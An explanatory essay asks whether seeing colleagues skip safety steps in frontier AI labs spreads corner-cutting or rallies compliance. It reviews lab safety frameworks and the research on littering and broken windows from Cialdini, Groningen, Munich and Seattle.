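# How visible rule-breaking spreads or checks safety corner-cutting inside AI labs

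## What is safety corner-cutting in an AI lab, and who sees it?

Safety corner-cutting means skipping, shortening or weakening a safety step that an organization's own rules or stated standards call for. It happens on building sites, in hospitals and in power plants, and it can happen in the companies that build the most capable AI models. Colleagues who notice it may decide they can do the same, or they may follow the rule more strictly. Psychologists have studied both reactions for decades, mostly among strangers in public places. Nobody appears to have run a field experiment on them inside an AI company, so the evidence has to come from other settings, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI labs.

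A frontier AI lab ("lab" for short) is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

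### What the labs promise

A lab sets out its promises in a safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The research organization METR proposed the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks follow much the same steps, though the details differ.

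Dangerous-capability tests come first. They check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into a computer network unaided. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing a new frontier model this way before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. The results determine which safeguards the model needs, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use it, and protection against theft. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until further safeguards bring that risk down.

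At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on the company's periodic risk reports to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for the policy. When a lab releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. California requires a report of this kind by the time the model is released, and a system card meets the requirement.

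Other promises concern daily work. OpenAI runs its models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and restricts outgoing connections by default. It also counts employee reports among the ways it detects safety incidents. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that the company may have broken its own policy and updates its board on them every quarter.

### Breaking a rule, hollowing it out, changing it

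Suppose a team at a lab has planned twenty dangerous-capability tests for a new model. A week before the launch date, it has run ten. None found anything alarming, and the team ships the model. Another team, working on the next model, opens the shared results page and sees blank rows for the other ten tests.

Whether the first team broke a written rule depends on where the number twenty came from. If the lab's framework requires twenty tests, the team broke it. That is also a legal matter, because the California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and creates civil penalties. But a framework may not set a number. OpenAI's refers to a suite of evaluations and a holistic judgement of the results, and Google acknowledges in its own that assessment will often involve some subjective analysis. Ten tests might satisfy either framework and fall short only of the team's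 plan. That would still be corner-cutting, because the plan was the stated standard, but an outsider could not show it from the framework alone.

The team could instead have technically followed its plan by running all twenty tests in the time meant for ten, giving the model one attempt at each task where a determined criminal would make a hundred. The results page would still have had an entry for every test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, lists "symbolic compliance" among the hazards of an organization's culture and describes people who carry out risk management activities as an end in themselves. This kind of corner-cutting is the hardest to notice because a hurried test and a thorough one can look the same in the recorded results.

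The lab can also amend the rule so that ten tests are enough, in which case nobody who runs ten is breaking it. The amendment may be sound, because tests go stale and people learn which ones matter, or it may just lower the rule to what staff already do. OpenAI changed a limit of this sort in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said that it would release no model above "medium" risk, and it now said that it would consider releasing "high risk" models once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. Whether that made releases less safe depends on how good those steps are.

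In practice the three overlap. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version of its framework. Its latest round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic counted this too as a departure from what its policy literally required, although a test without those techniques looks complete to most onlookers. The company judged the risk minimal in every case, and running late in order to test better is different from rushing. Even so, a staff member could see the episode either as an honest repair of a badly drafted rule or as a sign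 that missing a deadline gets it extended.

### Who notices, and what they conclude

How the neighbouring team interprets the ten blank rows depends on two kinds of belief, which *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others in a setting do, and they use it as a shortcut in deciding how to act: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." An injunctive norm is what people believe others in the setting approve or disapprove of, and it influences them through the prospect of praise or blame. The two usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse, but everyone in an office could disapprove of half-finished testing and still do it. *The "is" and the "ought"* (Fugas, Melia and Silva, 2011) applies the distinction to the workplace and treats supervisors and coworkers as separate sources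 of each norm. An engineer's beliefs about what colleagues do may therefore differ from their beliefs about what the boss will tolerate.

The release team's members know the most, including what the plan was, who decided to stop, and whether anyone argued. If the decision took two minutes, they learn that this is normal at the lab.

The neighbouring team sees that ten tests are missing but not why, and may suppose that someone senior agreed. If nothing happens to the release team afterwards, the neighbours will probably conclude that the lab tolerates half-finished testing. If the model then does no visible harm, they will probably also conclude that the ten tests were never needed. This last inference is the weakest, because dangerous-capability tests look for rare and severe failures, and a month without incident is almost no evidence about those. It is also tempting, and it underlies what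 the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed.

Leaders rely on what staff report to them, and "the tests found nothing" can be true even if staff ran only ten tests. When leaders learn of the gap between the report and the testing, everyone else learns from their response what the lab approves of. Some labs deliberately increase the number of people who could notice such gaps. Anthropic has committed to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, many of whom can compare a report with what they know of the work. This allows more people to object to a shortcut, but if none of them does, more people have also seen it go unchallenged.

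Rival labs and the public see the release date and the system card. A card that reports ten test results looks complete unless it mentions the ten tests that were skipped, and a competitor might take it as a guide to how much testing is now usual. The public would more likely learn of the missing tests from a leak, a lawsuit or the lab's own admission, and would see them as a scandal. The California law, in AGORA's copy, requires more disclosure than before. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance with its framework. A skipped test is still not in itself a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days. That category covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Developers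 must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification, so outsiders can see a lab loosen a rule far more easily than they can see a team ignore one.

Much of what insiders conclude will depend on the lab's safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organization treats risk in practice. An international group of nuclear safety advisers introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the same group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group wanted operators to state plainly that safety comes before project schedules where necessary, and warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. By that standard, the launch date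 should not have determined how many tests the team ran.

The advisers also expected every organization to answer, "But this is what we do already", and outsiders who try to judge a lab's culture face the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for its speak-up culture and 50% for its wider risk culture, quoting the company's own documents as evidence. A written promise to protect people who report problems is useful, but it does not show that anyone would report the ten blank rows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore urges auditors to look beyond whether safety policies exist and check whether the organization looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

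### Does the sight of it spread or rally?

On the simplest view, people imitate, so seeing a violation go unpunished makes someone more likely to commit one in any setting. Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that a violation draws attention to what everybody else has done. Seeing one more offender then encourages violations if most people have already broken the rule, but makes onlookers more careful if most have kept it, because a lone offender makes everyone else's compliance stand out.

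Cialdini and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other in a hospital parking garage, with 139 people returning to their cars. The researchers had either littered the floor or cleaned it. A confederate walked towards each visitor and either dropped a handbill or passed by without dropping one. Each visitor then found a handbill on their windscreen, with no bin in sight. In the littered garage, 54% of those who had seen the confederate litter dropped theirs, against 32% of those who had not. In the clean garage, 6% of those who had seen the confederate litter did so, against 14% of those who had not. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant on its own, and the rallying prediction rests on the drop from 14% to 6%. *Social Norms*, a FORRT teaching text, adds a caution from a 2021 replication that even a single piece of litter can lead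 people to litter.

The experiment's percentages will not transfer to a lab. A driver loses nothing by keeping a handbill and will probably never meet the confederate again, whereas an engineer has their own launch date to meet, will see the release team at lunch, and can ask them what happened. But the experiment does suggest looking at the rest of the results page in the example. If every earlier release has a full set of rows, the ten blanks stand out as one team's lapse, and the two accounts predict different behaviour from neighbouring teams. If half the page is already blank, both accounts predict more blanks.

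### Contagion or a common cause

Now suppose that a month later the neighbouring team also ships after half its tests. This may be contagion, meaning that the team cut its tests because it saw the first team do so. But the two teams may also have had a common cause, such as the same launch season, shortage of computing time or impatient executive, that would have led each to cut its tests even if it had never heard of the other.

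*Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's safety regulator, the HSA, distinguishes routine violations, where breaking the rule has become the normal way of working, from situational ones, which come from the pressures of the job. Britain's regulator, the HSE, lists time pressure, workload and morale among the conditions that make human failure more likely. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour*, a chapter of the book *The Human Contribution*, describes routine corner-cutting as the path of least effort and partly blames clumsy procedures, which every team in a company may share. Kroll and colleagues describe the technology industry as permanently rushed. If they are right, AI labs are under time pressure nearly all the time, which could lead many people to take shortcuts without copying each other. A cluster of shortcuts in a lab is therefore weak evidence of copying.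 A survey in which the people who see the most corner-cutting also admit to the most would be weak evidence for the same reason.

Better evidence would separate the effect of what people saw from the effect of the pressure they were under. One could compare teams that had the same deadline but differed in whether they could see the results page. If only the teams with access cut their tests, the deadline alone doesn't explain the cuts. A team that trims its testing as soon as its launch date is moved earlier, before any other team has done so, is responding to the date. If shortcuts stop when the pressure lifts, that suggests the pressure caused them. When they continue, people's idea of what is normal may have shifted, although habit could produce the same result. A deadline can also lead to the first half-tested release, and seeing that release can lead to the second.

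The cleanest method is for a researcher to control who sees what. Hurried and patient drivers came through the parking garage under every condition, so hurry is unlikely to explain the differences between conditions. Experimenters in the Dutch city of Groningen later used the same approach to test whether seeing one rule broken leads people to break a different one.

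## Do people break more rules after seeing others break them?

The experimenters in Groningen were testing an idea that had already changed policing in many cities. In 1982 the political scientist James Q. Wilson and the criminologist George Kelling argued that visible disorder, such as a broken window that nobody mends, leads to more disorder and in time to serious crime. In the mid-1990s New York removed graffiti and swept the streets in a campaign based on this "broken windows theory", and petty crime fell. But crime might have fallen anyway, and something else, such as poverty, might cause both run-down streets and high crime.

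Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, dealt with this problem by creating the disorder themselves. They distinguished the contextual norm, the rule participants see that someone has broken, from the target norm, the rule participants then keep or break. In the littered parking garage of Cialdini and colleagues, the two were the same rule, so any increase in littering was a same-norm effect. In their Groningen experiments, Keizer and colleagues always used different rules. If people who see graffiti drop more litter, that is a cross-norm effect. This would be more worrying for an AI lab, because a team that saw half-finished testing might then become careless about computer security as well.

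### Six experiments in Groningen

Each experiment compared a tidy version of a public place with a disorderly version, in which people had visibly broken the contextual norm. A hidden observer counted how many passers-by broke the target norm.

| Place | Contextual norm | Target norm | People (tidy, disorderly) | Broke target norm, tidy | Broke target norm, disorderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley with parked bicycles | No graffiti | No littering | 77, 77 | 33% | 69% |
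| Car park entrance | No locking bicycles to the fence | No entry through the gap in the fence | 44, 49 | 27% | 82% |
| Supermarket parking garage | Return shopping carts | No littering | 60, 60 | 30% | 58% |
| Bicycle shed near a station | No fireworks in the weeks before New Year's Eve | No littering | 50, 46 | 52% | 80% |
| Mailbox | No graffiti | No stealing | 71, 60 | 13% | 27% |
| Mailbox | No littering | No stealing | 71, 72 | 13% | 25% |

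The same 71 people served as the tidy comparison in both mailbox experiments.

In the littering experiments, people returned to their bicycle or car and found a flyer on the handlebar or windscreen. The alley had no bins, so people had to litter or take the flyer with them. At the car park, the experimenters put up a fence with a gap about 50 centimetres wide. One sign on the fence banned locking bicycles to it, and another directed drivers to an entrance 200 metres away. Four bicycles stood a metre from the fence in the tidy version and were chained to it in the disorderly version. At the mailbox, an envelope with a visible €5 note stuck out of the slot, and anyone who left it alone or pushed it in counted as honest.

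Keizer's (2010) thesis, *The spreading of disorder*, describes the precautions behind these set-ups. The team painted the alley wall overnight and, for the disorderly version, sprayed only simple tags, since passers-by might take anything more elaborate for art. They smeared petroleum jelly on the handles of the stray carts so that arriving shoppers would not put them away, and they threw firecrackers in several directions to sound like a group having fun around the corner. They also picked up every dropped flyer at once. Otherwise, later arrivals might have littered because they saw litter, and the team would have mistaken a same-norm effect for a cross-norm one.

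The shopping cart experiment is the closest parallel to an AI lab's promises because the rule was a private company's request, posted on a sticker at the garage door, with no penalty for ignoring it. Keizer and colleagues included it to test whether the effect extended to rules of that kind. Shoppers littered nearly twice as much when there were four stray carts. However, a lab pays its engineers and can dismiss them, while shoppers owe a supermarket very little.

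### Why one broken rule might lead to another

Keizer and colleagues explain these results with goal-framing theory. In this theory, people pursue three kinds of goal that often conflict: acting appropriately, feeling good right now, and gaining or protecting money and other resources. Someone who sees graffiti next to a sign forbidding it learns that other people there did not care about acting appropriately. This weakens their own concern for acting appropriately and strengthens the competing goals. What they do next depends on the temptation they face. A person with an unwanted flyer may drop it out of laziness, and a person looking at a €5 note may take it. Simple copying cannot explain these results, since dropping a flyer does not imitate graffiti.

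If this is right, the effect should hold for any rule that people regard as legitimate, whether a law, a police order or a company's request. Keizer and colleagues also argue that once several kinds of rule-breaking have spread, cleaning off the graffiti may no longer be enough, because people's general concern for acting appropriately has weakened.

Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, offer a different explanation, based on the chance of punishment. Passers-by do not know how likely anyone is to rebuke or report them, and for a small offence it is not worth the effort to find out, so they judge from what they can see. Litter still lying there suggests that nobody stopped the people who dropped it, and an onlooker may infer that nobody will stop the next offender either, whichever rule that person breaks. Onlookers have further reason to commit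 the same offence, because one more flyer on a filthy floor makes hardly any difference and they do not expect severe punishment for something that many others have already done.

If this account is right, disorder should matter less as the stakes rise. Someone tempted by a large sum has good reason to think about the actual risk of getting caught, instead of relying on a quick impression as people do when deciding whether to drop a flyer.

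Keizer and colleagues had anticipated this type of explanation. They point out that the Groningen police generally tolerate littering but not theft, so litter around a mailbox doesn't indicate whether the police would pursue a thief. This is a good answer about the police, but a weaker one against Keuschnigg and Wolbring, who also count disapproval from bystanders as a punishment. People could still take litter as a sign that nobody nearby would speak up. None of the experiments asked passers-by what they expected to happen to them, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

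Suppose a lab installs an automatic check that catches every missing test. If staff decide whether to cut corners based on their chance of getting caught, the check should stop half-finished testing from spreading. If seeing others take shortcuts has made staff care less about acting properly, the check will protect the tests, but staff will remain more willing to cut corners wherever no such check exists.

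### Doubts about the Groningen results

Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, raised many objections to this series of experiments, including later ones on prohibition signs. They pointed to confounding factors, observer bias, the lack of a scoring protocol, and the failure to check whether two observers would record the same behaviour in the same way. They also argued that the statistical tests produced too many false positives.

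The alley experiment could be confounded because the wall was clean on one day and had graffiti on another. Keizer kept the hours and the cloudy weather the same, but the effect of any other difference between the two days would look like an effect of the graffiti. Observer bias is also plausible, since whoever watched the cyclists could presumably see the wall and so knew which result the theory predicted while deciding what counted as littering.

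One statistical objection is that the standard test assumes each person decides independently. At the car park, drivers may have followed someone they saw squeeze through the gap, so a few bold people could have shifted the whole percentage. The experimenters counted people who arrived together as one case, but a stranger who arrived a minute later could still have copied them. Wicherts and Bakker also object to sequential testing, in which researchers check the results as they come in to decide whether to continue, and to multiple testing, in which they run many comparisons. Both make it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance.

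Even so, the larger differences remain. If everyone had decided independently, chance alone would almost never produce a gap like the one at the fence, between 27% and 82%. But drivers following one another could have widened that gap a good deal, so the 55-point difference is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

The theft results are much more fragile. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if disorder had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Keizer and colleagues reported p-values of 0.035 for theft beside graffiti and 0.047 for theft beside litter. But the chi-square statistics they reported, 4.122 and 3.545, correspond to p-values of about 0.042 and 0.060 in the usual two-sided test, so the litter result misses the threshold. The reported p-values match a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which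 counts only differences in the predicted direction. A one-sided test can be reasonable when a theory predicts the direction, as this one did, but it is more lenient.

The headline finding that graffiti or litter doubles theft also depends on the behaviour of very few people. Both comparisons use the same nine thefts among the 71 people who passed the tidy mailbox. If one more of those 71 had taken the letter, the two-sided p-value for graffiti would have been about 0.07.

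In their reply, *Doing field studies* (2014), Keizer and colleagues accepted that field studies allow only limited randomization and control. They described how such studies are done in practice and argued that an effect should be judged by cumulative results, both from strict replications and from tests in other places with other methods. That is a fair standard, and several teams have since produced such results.

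### Munich: litter, red lights and lost letters

Keuschnigg and Wolbring ran three experiments in Munich. In the first, they attached flyers to bicycles outside two student dormitories, then did so again a week later after scattering rubbish bags, empty bottles and cardboard boxes around the parking areas. The share of cyclists who dropped the flyer rose from 34.7% to 53.9%, a statistically significant same-norm effect. But the tidy week came first at both dormitories, so many students in the littered week were finding a pointless flyer for the second time. Keuschnigg and Wolbring acknowledge that annoyance could have contributed and recommend random timing in future.

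The second experiment took place at four pedestrian crossings in a city where bystanders often rebuke people who cross on red. The researchers watched people who arrived alone at a red light with no traffic coming. Of those who saw nobody cross, 18.4% crossed on red, compared with 44.8% of those who saw another pedestrian do it.

This is the Munich experiment that most resembles one engineer watching another, but it is also the weakest. Only 29 people saw a violation, so the 44.8% represents 13 people. The pedestrians who crossed first also seem to have been members of the public rather than the researchers' assistants. They may have crossed because the road was clear for a long way or because they were late for a train, and the person standing next to them may have had the same reason. This is the same common-cause problem that makes two hurried teams in a lab hard to interpret.

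In the third experiment, the researchers left an addressed envelope, with money showing through its window, on the ground by a mailbox. In the disorderly version, two wrecked bicycles hung from a railing nearby. The researchers alternated between the tidy and disorderly versions, so an unusual day is less likely to explain the results. Of the 270 people in each version, 19.3% mailed the letter in tidy surroundings and 11.9% in disorderly ones. Theft rose from 13.3% to 20.4%. Both differences were significant, and both are cross-norm effects if mailing a stranger's lost letter counts as a weak social rule.

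The envelope held €5, €10 or €100. Theft rose from 10.0% to 21.1% with €5, and from 15.6% to 25.6% with €10, though the second rise was not quite significant. With €100 it was 14.4% in both versions. Keuschnigg and Wolbring take this as support for their view that people pay less attention to their surroundings when a decision could have serious consequences for them. It may be, but each version had only 90 people for each sum, and the difference between an 11-point effect at €5 and no effect at €100 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14). The €100 result is consistent with the punishment account but is only weak evidence for it.

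Keuschnigg and Wolbring also asked whether disorder has more influence in close-knit places. With disorder present, littering rose from 24% to 48% in a dormitory where residents choose new students themselves and feel attached to the place, and from 46% to 62% in one where a central office assigns most of the rooms. The researchers attribute the difference to disorder being more informative where people expect order. If so, visible rule-breaking would have more influence in a lab whose staff know each other well and take pride in their standards. But the two increases differ by only about nine points, and a comparison of two buildings is far too little evidence for that conclusion. Theft showed the opposite pattern, with disorder having a significant effect only in the less cohesive district.

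### Bigger tests in the Netherlands and Seattle

Fewer than 700 people took part in the six Groningen experiments. *Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker, 2017) repeated and extended them with 84 experiments on 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. Signs of disorder did influence behaviour, but less than the original results had suggested, and the effect varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Effects often shrink when a large study follows a small one with striking results. The larger study supports the idea that disorder matters, but it also means that nobody should expect stray carts or graffiti to double littering everywhere.

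The hardest test of the theft result comes from Seattle, which has much more property crime than Groningen. *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (Lanfear, 2017) describes the method. The researchers dropped a stamped envelope with a visible $5 bill near a mailbox and watched from a seat within a block, such as at a café table. In the tidy version, they cleared away litter and put up a handmade "Yard Sale" sign. In the disorderly version, they scattered local rubbish and put up a copy of the sign covered in graffiti. They alternated the order of the two versions from day to day and recorded everyone who walked past, including those who ignored the letter.

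*Disorder and Social Control*, by Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach, gives results for 3,481 passers-by in 20 areas of the city. In the tidy version, 28 of 1,700 people (1.6%) stole the letter and 10.4% mailed it. In the disorderly version, 28 of 1,781 (1.6%) stole it and 7.6% mailed it.

Graffiti seemed to double theft in Groningen. If disorder had done the same in Seattle, about 59 people would have taken the letter in the disorderly version rather than 28. The Seattle figures make a doubling unlikely, but there were so few thefts that an increase of up to about 60% remains possible. People probably did notice the rubbish, since they mailed the letter less often when it was there.

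Theft looks far rarer in Seattle than in Groningen, partly because Lanfear and colleagues counted so many people who walked past. Leaving those people out may give a fairer comparison. Of the 368 who either mailed the letter or took it, 13.7% took it in the tidy version and 17.1% in the disorderly one. This small rise is in the same direction as the Groningen result, but it is well within the range of chance. Lanfear and colleagues also raise the possibility that rubbish made the envelope harder to spot. That would have reduced both mailing and theft, and could have hidden a modest increase in dishonesty among the people who did notice the envelope. The Munich researchers counted only people who had noticed the letter and still found that disorder reduced mailing.

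Theft was lower in parts of Seattle where residents had said in an earlier survey that their neighbours would step in if, for example, children were fighting. The link weakened once Lanfear and colleagues controlled for the sex and race of the passers-by and whether they were walking in a group. The finding fits an older argument by the sociologists Sampson and Raudenbush, who studied Chicago in the 1990s. They proposed that disorder and crime mostly go together because both flourish where neighbours are unwilling or unable to intervene. If the same holds in an AI lab, untidy records and skipped tests both appear on teams where nobody challenges their colleagues, and tidying the records would do little to stop people skipping tests.

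A companion experiment measured how often passers-by challenge litterers. An assistant dropped litter in full view of them, near a bin and a sign forbidding littering. In half the trials, the researchers had already made the street disorderly. Passers-by rebuked the litterer in 26 of 576 trials, 13 times in tidy surroundings and 13 times in disorderly ones. This suggests that disorder in Seattle is not a reliable sign of a lower risk of rebuke, although with so few rebukes the experiment could have detected only a large difference. People may still believe that disorder means a lower risk, and Keuschnigg and Wolbring's explanation depends on that belief.

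Passers-by put the litter in the bin without saying anything 17 times in the tidy version and 10 times in the disorderly one. Lanfear and colleagues interpret this as another case of disorder discouraging small acts of public spirit. The raw counts alone are weak evidence for that (p ≈ 0.17), but the difference is in the same direction as the result for unmailed letters. The team also lists a 2022 repeat of the mailbox experiment in Oxford, with 3,808 passers-by.

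### Living with disorder for years

The broken windows theory has always covered slow neighbourhood decline as well as people's immediate reactions to disorder, such as a littered mailbox they walk past. Lanfear sets out the steps of this decline. Disorder frightens residents, who go out less and stop dealing with strangers. Those who can afford to move away do so. Fewer people remain who would object to an offence, so offences increase, and so does disorder. Field experiments cannot test this process because the experimenters remove the rubbish at the end of the day. Keuschnigg and Wolbring acknowledge that their own experiments did not follow the spread of disorder over time.

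Daniel O'Brien and colleagues at Northeastern University used meta-analyses to pool the results of nearly 300 studies of neighbourhood disorder (Northeastern University, 2019). They found no consistent evidence that disorder makes residents more aggressive or lowers their opinion of their neighbourhood, and concluded that it does not cause people to commit more crime. They did find that people in disorderly neighbourhoods have more mental health problems.

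O'Brien and colleagues also identified two reasons why earlier studies had found more support for the theory. Many had not allowed for income, and poor neighbourhoods tend to have both more disorder and more crime. Others had asked the same residents to rate the disorder around them and to describe their fears or their health, but someone who is anxious about crime may notice more graffiti. Studies of this second kind produced the strongest support, more than those in which researchers inspected the streets themselves.

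The meta-analyses weaken the case that petty disorder leads, through a long chain of steps, to serious crime. They do not refute the Groningen experiments, because a person could be more likely to drop a flyer beside graffiti and still be no more likely to commit a burglary after ten years on the same street.

The slow process may matter more than the quick one in an AI lab. Engineers who care about thorough testing could get tired of objecting or leave for another employer, and the remaining staff would then meet less resistance when they cut a test short. The research on neighbourhoods doesn't show whether this happens in companies, because residents and employees have very different reasons to stay, leave or speak up.

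### Cheap shortcuts and serious ones

The same-norm effect has the best support. In the garage studied by Cialdini and colleagues and outside the Munich dormitories, people littered more where there was already litter, and both proposed explanations allow for this. Cross-norm effects on minor behaviour probably exist too, but are likely to be smaller than those measured in Groningen. The claim that disorder makes passers-by more likely to steal has the weakest support. It rests on borderline results in Groningen and a modest increase in Munich, and the larger Seattle experiment did not reproduce it.

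If these findings applied to the lab in the earlier example, the neighbouring team that saw ten blank rows would be most likely to leave rows blank itself. It would be less likely to start ignoring other rules, such as those on which websites a model may reach during testing, and there would be little reason to expect it to start falsifying results.

This pattern is less reassuring for AI labs, because the serious offences in the street experiments were also the risky ones for the offender. Pocketing €100 could lead to trouble with the police, while dropping a flyer could draw a frown. In a lab, breaking a rule can cause serious harm to others at little risk to the person who breaks it. An engineer who gives a model one attempt at a dangerous task instead of a hundred saves an afternoon and will probably never face consequences, even though the missing attempts might have shown that the model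 could help someone make a weapon. For the engineer, skipping them is as quick and low-risk as dropping a flyer, and other people's behaviour seems to influence decisions of that kind most.

In both Munich and Seattle, fewer people mailed the lost letters where there was disorder. Mailing one was a small favour that nobody could have demanded, and safety work includes many such favours. The neighbouring team may have no duty to ask about the blank rows, and a researcher who notices a flaw in another group's test may have to spend an evening explaining it. If shortcuts elsewhere in the company make people less willing to do these favours, a lab could lose their help even if nobody breaks another rule. This is an extrapolation from the letter studies, and nobody has tested it on engineers.

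As with the parking garage, the percentages can't be used to predict what happens in a lab, where the influence could be weaker or stronger. It could be weaker because passers-by decide alone and in seconds, while a release takes weeks of meetings where somebody can object. But it could also be stronger, since an engineer sees the same results page every day and depends on the good opinion of the people who filled it in.

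Not everyone responds to disorder by adding to it. Lanfear and colleagues tried to measure how quickly people would clear up litter beside magazine racks in Seattle, and defaced some of the racks with graffiti and stickers. In Ravenna, an affluent neighbourhood, residents complained online that the racks were an eyesore. Somebody cut the locks on two racks and removed them, and the researchers had to give up the experiment. A rack in Capitol Hill, another part of the city, stood undisturbed for a year.

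## When does a visible violation strengthen a rule?

Whoever removed the magazine racks in Ravenna had seen people break a rule and responded by enforcing it. The focus theory of Cialdini and colleagues is one attempt to predict when people will react like this. According to the theory, a norm guides behaviour mainly while people are thinking about it. Everyone in an AI lab may believe that models need thorough testing, but that belief will have little effect on the evening before a launch if nobody is thinking about it. When norms conflict, people tend to follow the one they are thinking about, whether that is the descriptive norm (what their colleagues do) or the injunctive norm (what their colleagues would approve of).

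A violation can therefore push behaviour in either direction, because it makes people notice their surroundings. The results from the hospital parking garage fitted this prediction, but the fall in littering in the clean garage, which matters most here, could easily have been due to chance.

### One piece of litter

Cialdini and colleagues tried again at an amusement park. They gave handbills to 358 visitors just before a bend in a path, and beyond the bend they had left between 0 and 16 identical handbills on the ground. When the path was clean, 18% of visitors dropped theirs, compared with 10% when there was one handbill on the ground and about 40% on the most littered paths. The decrease from 18% to 10% was in the predicted direction but again not statistically significant.

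Few people litter in clean places, so a further fall is hard to detect. For their third attempt, the researchers used more people and a more conspicuous piece of litter, the hollowed-out end of a watermelon. They put flyers in the mailboxes of 484 residents of a women's dormitory. When the floor was clean, 10.7% of residents littered. When it had only the watermelon rind on it, 3.6% did, and when the rind lay among plenty of other rubbish, 26.7% did. This time the fall from 10.7% to 3.6% was significant. About 7 of the 193 women who saw the lone rind littered, compared with the 21 or so expected at the clean-floor rate.

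A clean place stays clean longest if it starts with no litter, because the first piece takes a while to appear and the second begins to change what people think is normal there. The researchers therefore did not recommend planting litter. The same reasoning would apply to a lab tempted to tolerate one skipped test as a warning to everyone else.

Magnus Bergquist and colleagues repeated the littering research in 2021 and again found less littering in clean places than in littered ones. But they also found that a single piece of litter could lead people to litter, contrary to the results of Cialdini and colleagues.

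Cialdini and Jacobson (2021) replied in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing in replicating* that features of the new behavioural studies had put participants in a state of high arousal, which narrows what people notice and consider. They added that these results conflicted with the replication team's own study of psychological processes. This explanation may be right, but they offered it after seeing the results, and arousal does not always weaken a norm. Cialdini and colleagues published experiments on 552 adults in 2000 that used arousal as one of three ways to focus people on the rule against littering. People followed the rule when they were focused on it.

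Other work has looked at what people think when they see one piece of litter. In *Replication of Cialdini et al., 1990, Study 3*, Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2022) planned to show people photographs of four places and ask how strongly each made them think of five norms, including the one against littering. If focus theory is right, a single piece of litter should bring that norm to mind more than either a clean floor or a filthy one. Dear-Ferguson (2025) ran a similar test with online videos. Participants found a single piece of litter more noticeable than a clean floor and expected more disapproval for littering beside it than for littering in a mess. These results fit the theory's account of attention, but they are weaker evidence about behaviour because participants watching a video had no litter of their own to dispose of.

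The safest conclusion is that people litter less where others have not littered. It is unsettled whether a single violation makes them even more careful. An AI lab with a nearly perfect testing record could reasonably hope that one lapse would not spread, but it shouldn't count on the lapse making other teams stricter.

### Someone picks it up

Cialdini and colleagues found a stronger influence by accident. On a windy day in the parking garage, the litter they had scattered blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there. Almost nobody who saw the confederate drop a handbill that day littered, although most people had on previous days.

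The researchers then tested this deliberately on 127 hospital visitors, with the litter either scattered or swept into three large piles. Visitors could see in both cases that many people had littered, but the piles also showed that somebody minded. After the confederate dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors littered when the rubbish was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. When the confederate only walked past, 33% littered when it was scattered and 29% when it was in piles.

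In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993) made disapproval of littering easier to see. As each of 173 library visitors approached the parking lot, a confederate dropped a fast-food bag, picked one up from the ground or just walked by. The visitors then found handbills on their windscreens.

| What the confederate did | Visitors who littered, clean lot | Visitors who littered, littered lot |
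|---|---|---|
| Walked by | 37% | 38% |
| Dropped a bag | 11% | 30% |
| Picked up a bag | 7% | 4% |

Few people littered after seeing someone pick up a bag, whatever the state of the lot. Seeing someone drop a bag made a clear difference only in the clean lot, where littering fell from 37% to 11%. This further supports the idea that a lone violation can make people careful, though the result comes from the same research team and from groups of about 29 people.

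Two other results in the table don't fit the simplest version of the theory. When the confederate just walked by, people littered as much in the clean lot as in the littered one. They may not have noticed the floor, as focus theory would suggest, but most studies do find a difference between clean and littered settings. Dropping a bag in the littered lot also didn't increase littering, although dropping a handbill in the garage had. Reno and colleagues suggest that visitors learned little from a stranger's bag about what to do with a handbill. If so, people copy a violation most readily when it closely matches the choice they face.

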